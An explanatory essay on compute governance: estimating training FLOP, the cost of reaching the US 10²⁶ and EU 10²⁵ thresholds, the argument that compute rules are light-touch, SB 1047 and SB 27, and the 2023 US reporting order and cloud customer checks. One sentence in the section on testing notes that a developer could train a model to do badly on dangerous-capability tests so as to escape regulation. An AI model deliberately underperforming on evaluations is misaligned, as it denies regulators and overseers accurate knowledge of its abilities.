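# Compute Governance as a Light-Touch Alternative to Broader AI Regulation

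## Computing power, thresholds and what counts as light-touch

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power it runs on. "Compute" refers to both that computing power and the specialised chips that supply it. Training one of the most capable AI models takes tens of thousands of these chips, and few organisations can pay for that many. Some researchers and legislators therefore argue that governments can regulate advanced AI lightly, by monitoring or limiting compute at a few companies and leaving everyone else alone.

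Governments have already tried compute thresholds, which set a number of operations above which a rule applies. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report on any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, describes it as the first live example of such a threshold. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a threshold a tenth as high, at 10²⁵. Whom these thresholds affect depends largely on how many chips and how much money it takes to reach them.

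### Training and the FLOP

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Developers train it by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. A language model is trained mostly on text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and it predicts the next token. Running the finished model is called inference, and the computing power this takes is called inference compute.

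A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. The two differ in the same way as the distance a car has travelled and its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week and would need about 10,000 years to reach 10²⁶.

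Many developers do not publish an operation count, but anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate one:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Passing one token forward through the model to get a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

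A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has an estimated training compute of 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. Published figures for Meta's largest Llama 3 model match the formula. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

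The formula leaves out some computation, including part of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others around it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, also leaves out attention because it typically took less than 10% of the total computation in models of the time. That share grows when developers train on very long passages.

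Mixture-of-experts models need a larger correction because they send each token through only some of their parameters. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, a convention that *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still follows. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, would therefore take an estimated 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. It would have two and a half times as many parameters as the model in the worked example but fall below both thresholds.

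There is also no agreed standard for which operations to count. Most of the arithmetic traditionally happens in pre-training, the long first run on general data, after which developers refine the model in shorter stages. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. By their figures, the later stages usually add around 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. The EU's text also counts the later stages and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler do not think the exact method of measurement matters much, because training compute at the frontier grows about fourfold a year. On that trend, a developer who gets 10% of its compute excluded from the count would still cross the threshold less than a month later. This argument works less well for a company that means to stay just below a threshold than for one that keeps scaling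 up. The more compute a developer uses in the later stages, the more it matters whether they count.

### From operations to dollars

The cost of reaching a compute threshold depends on a chip's useful speed and its rental price. Estimates commonly use Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, but no training run keeps every chip busy all the time. Suppose each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak, and rents for $2 an hour.

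Then a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, and costs about $140 million. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million.

Both assumptions are open to challenge. On speed, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of how to filter dangerous material out of training data, measured 5.58 × 10¹⁴ on its own H100s. Those runs used 128 chips, though, and a run across tens of thousands generally loses more time to communication and breakdowns. On price, Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise* put the H100 at just under $2 an hour in January 2026. It has gone up since. In mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 and the median advertised rate at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The cost of 10²⁶ FLOP moves accordingly:

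| Useful operations per second | Rent per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 10¹⁴ | $2.00 | 69 million | $140 million |
| 4 × 10¹⁴ | $2.74 | 69 million | $190 million |
| 4 × 10¹⁴ | $3.53 | 69 million | $245 million |
| 5.58 × 10¹⁴ | $2.00 | 50 million | $100 million |
| 5.58 × 10¹⁴ | $2.74 | 50 million | $136 million |

Newer chips cut the hours more reliably than the bill. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, by the reckoning of Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks AI's inputs. At the same 40% efficiency it would bring the 69 million chip-hours down to about 30 million. But faster chips also rent for more. Nvidia's B200 stood at $9.52 an hour in late November, as EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported, so it would have to do about three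 and a half times the work of a $2.74 H100 just to break even. (Digital Citizen's figures put the gap nearer two or three times. This market has no single price.)

A compute threshold that counts operations regardless of number width gets cheaper to reach as developers train with narrower numbers. Halving the width of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, and leading labs now widely train with 8-bit numbers.

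These sums exclude staff, failed runs and the experiments that come before the final run, but they are good enough to show who could afford to reach the thresholds. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the company spends $140 million in about a day and a half. A university department could not afford that, though a well-funded start-up could afford the $14 million for 10²⁵.

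### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

The standard case for using compute as a regulatory handle comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compare it with the other things that go into a model and with the finished model itself, on four properties. Detectability is how hard the thing is to hide, and excludability how easily its holder can keep others from using it. Quantifiability is how well anyone can measure it. Supply chain concentration is how few companies produce it. Their ratings are these:

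| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how governments regulate AI. Four of the authors acknowledge this in a summary of the paper and call such suspicion healthy. But the physical facts behind the ratings are solid enough. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and it sits in an industrial building that needed permits and a grid connection. While one customer uses a chip, another cannot. An algorithm has no such physical footprint,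 and once it is published, anyone can copy it for free. The US government found in the 1970s that it could not keep the RSA encryption method to itself.

Concentration in the AI chip industry has changed since 2024 but remains high. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at more than 90%. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had about 65.5% of newly shipped AI computing capacity, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Part of the drop is due to the second measure being wider, since it includes the chips Google designs.

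Concentration helps a regulator most in the ownership of compute, because a government that wants to know who is training large models has only a few companies to ask. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of theirs from such firms and other cloud providers.

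A regulator still has to ask data centre operators what their chips are computing, because a satellite image doesn't show this and most data centres do ordinary work alongside AI. Compute is easier to govern than a file because chips are physical, but people can still move chips illegally. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024.

### Three uses of compute in a rule

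Regulators can use compute to decide whom a rule covers. A compute threshold then works like the turnover above which a business must register for sales tax. It defines a group, whose obligations may have nothing to do with chips. Sastry and colleagues distinguish this use of compute from governing the hardware itself. Its weakness is that compute is only a rough measure of danger. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. A threshold low enough to cover specialised models of that size would also cover a great many harmless ones.

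Governments can also use compute to monitor AI development. Developers might report large training runs, or owners might register their chips. Cloud companies might have to verify who is renting large amounts of compute, which is known as a customer check. Some of this requires little intrusion. For example, a cloud company can often tell whether a cluster is training a model or serving users without looking at the customer's files, because serving users needs constant internet traffic, while training usually reads data stored on site.

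The third use is to limit activity. Export controls do this by keeping advanced chips out of certain countries, and a compute cap would do it by restricting how much a company may use for a given purpose. Other ideas are more speculative, such as chips that can link up only in small groups, or a training run that starts only when several parties agree. (Governments can also hand out compute, through subsidised access for universities for instance, and that restricts nobody.)

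A compute threshold determines which companies a rule covers, but the burden on those companies depends on what the rule requires of them. Much of the argument about whether compute rules are light comes from treating the threshold as the whole rule. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could require a developer to send the government a short notice, pay for months of outside testing, or wait for a licence. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, want them to act as a first filter that prompts notification and a closer look at the model. They argue that compute alone should not generally determine which safety measures a company must take, because it is too crude a proxy for risk.

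### Five questions about burden

A light-touch rule asks little of few. Five questions bring out how far a given rule does so.

1. How many companies does it cover? The answer changes even when the law does not. More than 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and the group expects a fixed line to take in many more unless legislators raise it. Better training methods pull the other way, since they let a capable model stay below the line. Models are also not companies, and one developer may account for several.

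2. What must each company do? Sending a notice, publishing a safety plan, testing a model and guarding it against theft differ enormously in cost, and a law may require any mixture of them.

3. Does the company need permission first? A duty to report leaves the decision to train or release with the developer, while a licence moves it to the state. Critics of licensing warn that it would shut out competitors and invite large firms to capture the regulator.

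4. What do outsiders get to see? The outsiders may be a government office, an independent auditor or the public. Disclosure is a burden, and a store of commercially sensitive reports is a target for spies. A rule under which nobody outside the company sees anything is lighter, but then nobody outside can tell whether the company obeys it.

5. Who pays? Customer checks fall on cloud companies and technical checks on chipmakers, and a capable regulator costs taxpayers money. A rule can therefore cost AI developers very little because somebody else is carrying it.

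## Why rules based on computing power are said to be lighter

The argument that compute rules are light has four premises:

1. New dangerous capabilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute.
2. Training at that scale is so expensive that a compute threshold covers only a few rich companies.
3. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, and outsiders can check the figure without seeing the model or its data.
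4. Without a compute filter, every new model would need costly testing.

If all four claims are true, a government can pick out a few models by their compute, require tests of those, and leave every other developer alone. Advocates conclude that this is the lightest rule that would still catch new dangers.

Avital Balwit, who worked at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, presented an early version of this argument to general readers in the magazine Asterisk in 2023. Heim and Koessler followed in 2024 with a more careful academic version. Heim also co-wrote *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, so the two papers share a good deal. Its lead authors, Matteo Pistillo and Suzanne Van Arsdale, work at the Institute for Law & AI. The AI-policy newsletter Transformer made the argument most bluntly in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in October 2024, shortly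 after California's governor vetoed a compute-based bill.

### Dangers appear first in the largest models

Compute is linked to danger in three steps. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or it malfunctions, partly because more people rely on it. Heim and Koessler admit that each step holds only roughly. Larger models have done worse on some tasks, some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and the harm an ability does depends on who wants to use it and how well society can defend itself.

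The Transformer article depends on a weaker claim than this because it deals only with "anticipated" risks. These come from abilities that no model has yet but that the next generation might, such as giving an amateur real help with a bioweapon. To address these risks, it is enough that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

Detecting a new ability is easier than containing it, though. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three every year, an ability that first appears at 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 10²⁵ about two years later, when many more developers could reach it. The article mentions this problem in a footnote but doesn't address it.

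Researchers disagree about how far regulators should rely on the link between compute and risk. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds three camps in the literature: supporters of well-designed thresholds, critics who would avoid them altogether, and people who would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, questions whether passing a particular amount of compute changes a model's risk at all. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds. They have a point, since a threshold can help identify models that need closer review even if it measures danger poorly. But their reply doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, which would not be selected for review.

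Anthropic's recent models are the strongest challenge to this premise. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish. Training compute also doesn't account for what a model gains by reasoning for longer after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys existing compute rules and finds none that impose a duty tied to inference, though it still considers thresholds a useful first screen.

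### Only a few companies can afford it

Training runs that use more compute generally cost more, so a compute threshold exempts small developers without anyone having to define "small". Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million and one of 10²⁵ FLOP about $7 million. These estimates are half those calculated above, which assumed chips running at 40% of their peak speed. Heim and Koessler assume a rent of $1.80 per chip per hour, which they call optimistic, and their total also implies that the chips run at more than 70% of their 16-bit peak.

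*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also argues that rules based on computing power would be lighter, because they would cover few training runs. It predicts that only a few companies will be capable of frontier training, and that each will do one or two runs a year. If five companies each did two runs, a regulator would have ten models a year to examine.

The number of companies a threshold covers depends on where legislators set it. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The American threshold was above the frontier and covered no model known at the time, so it would apply only to future models. The European threshold was low enough to cover frontier models. An even lower threshold would cover many more. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* counts more than 200 models above 10²³ FLOP in 2024, compared with two in 2017.

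A fixed threshold also gets cheaper to reach. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubled every 2.1 years. At that rate, a 10²⁶ run would cost in about seven years what a 10²⁵ run costs today, though the rise in chip rents during 2026 shows that the decline isn't steady. Legislators can keep the rule narrow by adding a minimum cost in dollars, as California's did in the final version of SB 1047, which the governor vetoed.

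The EU's threshold and the American federal bills of 2026 both test whether compute rules spare smaller companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in November that a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs could impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

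### Compute can be estimated early and checked from outside

A developer has to choose a model's size and amount of training data before starting a large run, and those two numbers give an estimate of the compute the run will use. Regulators can therefore impose duties that apply during training, whereas tests of what a model can do have to wait until the model exists. The clearest example of such a duty is protection against theft, which does little good if it starts after someone has copied the model.

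Outsiders can check compute because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. These bills don't disclose a model's design or data, but they are a less precise measure of compute than advocates sometimes imply. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s for 100 days. At their peak 16-bit speed, the chips could perform 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performed the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second assumed earlier, the total would be 6.9 × 10²⁵. The bill alone therefore can't establish whether the run crossed the American threshold, or whether the chips trained one model or several. Outsiders could still use it to catch a company that reported a tenth of its true figure. Google and Meta own large numbers of chips, so no outside cloud company has billing records for much of their training.

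Balwit's proposal in Asterisk would give regulators much more information. Fewer than two dozen factories can make advanced AI chips, and the chips carry identifying numbers that are hard to remove. A registry would record who owns each chip. Anyone with a large number of chips would register a training run in advance, stating what the model was, which safety measures were in place and how its predecessor had done in tests. To check these declarations, Balwit suggests a method from Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral researcher at Harvard. Chips would occasionally save snapshots of their computations, software would remove the most sensitive details, and regulators would compare the rest with the declared run. She concedes that parts of this are still open research problems and that it might leak trade secrets. As a fallback, she proposes that data centres report large runs and check their customers'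 identities, which she thinks governments could require immediately.

Existing laws fall well short of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the regimes it examines all rely on companies' self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of verifying them. The premise therefore concerns what regulators could do. Evidence on whether they can would come from the cloud reporting in the 2023 US order and the newer proposals for checks on chips.

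The Transformer article argues from incentives instead. It says it is hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then brazenly lying to the government about it. That seems right about lying, but a company can also avoid a rule without breaking it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* says developers might build several models below the threshold and combine their outputs, or train in a country with looser rules.

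### Testing every model would cost too much

Critics of compute thresholds often say that regulators should look at what a model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* accepts that capabilities correspond more closely to risk than compute does, but lists several difficulties with measuring them. Test questions leak into training data, and small changes in wording can change a score. Evaluators have no standard method, and it is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. Outside evaluators need far more access than developers like to give, and a developer could avoid regulation by training a model to do badly on the relevant test.

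Rules based on computing power are also said to spare developers of smaller models the expense of testing. The Transformer article calls universal testing a "death knell for many startups" and predicts thousands of evaluations of models that were never likely to be dangerous. It gives no price for an evaluation, so the saving is hard to judge. If an evaluation cost $1 million, it would add less than 1% to the cost of a $140 million training run and 7% to a $14 million one, and it would double the cost of a model that took $1 million to train.

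The article's answer is a filter in two stages, in which compute decides who is tested and the results decide who is restricted. Using the models of 2024, it works like this:

1. The government sets a threshold above the compute of GPT-4, then a leading model, and below what it expects GPT-5 to need.
2. Developers test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication.
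3. The government restricts only the models whose results show a danger.
4. If a whole generation turns out to be safe, the government raises the threshold and waits for the next.

Heim and Koessler propose much the same sequence and add that a crude measure should lead to light, provisional duties, while a better measure can justify burdensome, final ones. They would still let a compute threshold trigger some precautions from the start, provided the company can drop them once tests show they aren't needed. They also want stricter duties at higher thresholds.

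Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes some duties only on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

These examples support having a filter that is easy to apply, but they don't show that it has to be based on compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists revenue, spending and compute thresholds as the kinds regulators commonly use. The Transformer article objects that the alternatives to compute track performance less well and that many of them can only be measured after release. This is a good objection to counting users but a weaker one to measuring spending, which a company can track before release.

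The article was written just after OpenAI released o1, a model that gained ability by reasoning for longer. It also suggests adjusting the filter by counting other kinds of compute or by covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold, though it calls the second option "a bit of a fudge". That option brings back the original difficulty, because a developer would have to test a model to find out whether the rule required testing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes every useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

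The premise also rests on the assumption that regulation means testing models before release. It should be judged against licensing, rules on particular uses and liability, since a liability rule, for example, needn't require any testing in advance.

### Mowshowitz's warning and the EU reply

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, warned the bill's opponents that they would like the alternative less. If governments could regulate neither compute nor models, he saw only "a choice between an EU-style regime and doing essentially nothing".

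He expects rules on uses to be heavier because they apply to everyone who deploys AI, including the start-ups and academics SB 1047 did not cover. He also expects the list of banned and required behaviours to keep growing. He thinks such rules would do little to prevent catastrophe, since people can turn a general-purpose model to almost any use once it is available.

The EU's AI Act also has a compute threshold. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate their models and reduce serious risks, among other duties. An EU-style regime therefore includes the kind of regulation that Mowshowitz contrasts with it. His complaint still applies to the rest of the Act, which bans some practices and regulates high-risk uses regardless of how much compute was used to train the model.

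A compute rule offered as a substitute for broader regulation lightens the total burden only if legislators would otherwise have passed something broader. The EU adopted both. Heim and Koessler support having both, and most requirements in their full framework don't depend on compute, because a threshold can't address problems such as hiring discrimination or copyright infringement. California hasn't tested Mowshowitz's prediction, since it passed another law with a compute threshold, SB 53, the following year.

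Mowshowitz also looked for evidence of the bill's burden in share prices. On September 17, 2024, the odds of SB 1047 becoming law fell from 46% to 20% on the betting site Polymarket. He saw no substantial movement in technology stocks then or when trading opened after the veto. This counts against the claim that the bill would have crippled the industry, because investors in Nvidia would have cared about that. But share prices are a poor test of moderate costs, since a company of Google's size could spend tens of millions of dollars on compliance without any visible effect on its shares, and most start-ups have no listed shares.

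### A narrow trigger can carry heavy duties

The four premises justify the threshold but put no limit on what a government may demand above it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites a 2023 proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil for a moratorium on large training runs, and a 2024 draft bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, that would require permits. Both use the same unit as the laws:

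| Rule or proposal | Threshold in FLOP | What it requires above the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports on plans, security and test results |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| Center for AI Policy draft, 2024 | 10²⁶ | A safety plan and a permit before training or release |
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | 10²⁴ | No training at all, at least initially |

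Compute is a convenient basis for strict rules as well as light ones, and for the same reasons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours compute thresholds because they are objective and allow early intervention, and it proposes using them to trigger a worldwide pause. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* praises the "low regulatory burden" of indexing rules to compute, but it would allow only developers who submit to oversight to train potentially risky frontier systems, which is licensing even if few companies need a licence.

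Balwit's scheme in Asterisk would also spare small academic projects and start-ups, but for large laboratories it includes fines, confiscation of chips and the power to stop a training run midway. She writes that a compute regime is only as good as the standards it enforces, and one standard she considers would limit how much bigger each model could be than the last one verified as safe.

Much of the disagreement over whether SB 1047 was light comes from counting different things. Mowshowitz had the small number of companies it covered in mind when he called it probably the "most light touch bill that we were ever going to get". Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, called it "a sweeping bill" and listed its provisions, which included customer checks by data centres and a new regulator for safety auditors. By the five questions above, the bill was light in how many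 developers it covered, but less so in what they had to do and who else had to pay.

California's SB 53 and SB 27 both use compute thresholds but impose very different duties. SB 53 mostly requires companies above its threshold to disclose information. SB 27, introduced in December 2026, would cap the share of compute that a company may use for frontier AI research and development. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill because it could slow AI development. It would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year. Many developers could meet the first condition for about $14 million, so the bill's narrow scope depends on the spending test.

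## The 2023 US order: developer reports and cloud customer checks

A compute threshold burdens companies least when those above it only have to supply information. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, is the closest any government has come to such a rule. It required developers of the largest models to tell the Commerce Department what they were training and how they protected it, but they could continue without waiting for a response. It also directed the department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models.

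### What developers had to report

The text in the Federal Register (2023) sets three thresholds, which applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own:

| What the threshold covers | Level |
| --- | --- |
| AI models in general | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| Computing clusters | A peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

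Developers above either model threshold had to report their current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters) and how they protected those weights. Finally, they had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, along with any fixes. Until the standards agency NIST issued guidance on such testing, a company had to submit results only if it had already run tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, or self-replication.

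Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, or half that if the count uses 8-bit arithmetic. A cluster just below the threshold, running at 40% of its peak, would take 29 days to complete 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for reporting a model. The cluster reports would therefore have missed many sites that could train a reportable model, though the developer would still have had to report the model itself.

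The biological threshold of 10²³ operations is a thousand times lower than the general one, though still too high to have covered AlphaFold 2. On the assumptions used earlier, that many operations cost about $140,000, which a university laboratory could afford. The argument that compute thresholds affect only a few rich companies therefore doesn't hold for this part of the order.

### The proposal for quarterly reports

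The job of collecting the reports went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It began on January 26, 2024 with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent system, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The system would have worked like this:

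1. Every quarter, a company emails BIS if it has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or acquired a cluster above the threshold, or plans to within six months.
2. BIS sends the company questions, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to send a fuller version. It has seven days to reply to any request for clarification.
4. A company with nothing further to report says so each quarter, and can stop after seven such quarters in a row.

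The questions had to cover the order's three subjects and a fourth, "other information" relevant to a model's safety and reliability or to national security, but BIS could also ask about other subjects.

BIS also settled some of the counting problems described earlier. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and it treated later stages, such as learning from human feedback, as part of training. For clusters, it raised the minimum link speed to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the requirement that all machines be in one data centre, so a company couldn't avoid the rule by spreading a cluster over neighbouring buildings.

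BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The lower bound of zero is odd, since BIS had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, but the confidentiality of the survey answers may explain the vagueness. BIS estimated that all the new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It gave no separate dollar figure, saying only that the extra work did not change the cost estimate for its surveys as a whole.

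If 15 companies shared those hours equally, each would spend about 333 a year, or two working weeks a quarter for one person. At an assumed $150 an hour, that comes to $50,000 a year per company. A single 10²⁶ run at $140 million costs 2,800 times as much. The estimate may well be low, because lawyers and security staff would want to review every answer, but even at ten times that amount, the reports would cost less than 1% of one run.

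The estimate omits biological models, which is a bigger gap than the hourly rate. BIS planned to cover them in a separate survey, so the 5,000 hours and the count of 15 companies exclude them. BIS certified that the proposal would not significantly affect small organisations because they could not usually get "vast computing power". That is right for the 10²⁶ threshold, but small laboratories might cross the 10²³ threshold for biological models.

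The reporting requirements were modest, but the legal powers behind them were broad. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony to assess whether US industry can support national defence. BIS therefore justified the reports largely by the needs of military suppliers. The law also kept companies' answers confidential unless the president decided that withholding them would harm national defence, so the public would have learned nothing from them about any particular company. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

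The proposal set no safety or reliability standards for models, although the Bureau of Industry and Security, in announcing it, called the information vital for ensuring that models met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". A developer whose model helped amateurs with bioweapons could have complied in full by reporting this and answering the follow-up questions on time. The government would then have known about the danger but needed another law to act on it.

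Some commenters wanted the rule to require more. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (2024), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, recommended fuller quarterly reports on testing and safety practices, a confidential channel for employees, and a registry of large collections of chips. A registry would have turned periodic reporting into continuous tracking, which is much less light-touch.

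### Revocation

The quarterly system never started. The proposal was still unfinished in mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Order 14110 with the order *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The revocation removed the instruction on which BIS had based the proposal.

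The reporting requirement lasted less than fifteen months, and for most of that time the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", according to BIS, so there is little experience to learn from. The survey suggests that a government can get answers from developers quickly, but nobody outside the government can judge whether the answers were accurate or useful.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's cybersecurity provisions as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. These provisions are even lighter for developers than the 2023 order's reporting requirements, because developers can decline to take part.

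### What a cloud company can see

With developer reports alone, the government has only the developer's word for what it trained. But most developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which have their own records, so customer checks give the government a second source.

The idea comes from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to identify their clients. Microsoft, a large cloud company, had already suggested something similar for AI when Egan and Heim (2023) worked out a scheme for the United States in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips.

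Under their scheme, the government would set a compute threshold with the industry and revise it as training became more efficient. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers who exceeded the threshold, check for signs of fraud, and keep records. They would report a customer to the Commerce Department if it matched the government's "high-risk" profile. A provider might therefore keep records on an ordinary American start-up with a large training run without ever reporting it. The government could also tell a provider to refuse service to a particular customer.

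The threshold is measured in operations and cloud companies bill in chip-hours, but Egan and Heim point out that one can be converted into the other. An H100 at its 16-bit peak performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so reaching a threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes at least 28 million chip-hours, or 14 million if the customer trains with 8-bit numbers. A customer who rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days uses 10.8 million chip-hours, which is below both figures, so the provider can tell from the bill alone that this customer has not reached the threshold.

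Bills are less helpful above that level, as the earlier example of 20,000 chips showed. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what else a provider could find out without opening a customer's files:

| What a regulator might want to know | Can the cloud company tell? |
| --- | --- |
| Who the customer is | Yes, if it verifies identity |
| How much compute the customer used | Roughly, from billing and hardware records |
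| Whether a job is large-scale training or inference | Probably, from technical data on how the chips are used |
| What data the model learned from | No, not without access to the customer's code and data |
| Whether the customer ran a particular safety test | No, for the same reason |

A cloud provider can best establish who is training a model and on what scale, and these are the facts that trigger a compute rule. It can't confirm most of what the 2023 order required developers to report, such as test results. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but they say this needs more research.

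They also give cloud companies a larger role than Egan and Heim do. Besides keeping records, providers would help protect models against theft, verify what customers had told the government, and in some cases cut off customers who broke the rules. Airlines already have similar duties, since they must keep security plans, check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some. Each added role demands more of the provider. In one of the paper's examples, a provider refuses to run an unlicensed model, so the customer check helps enforce a licensing regime.

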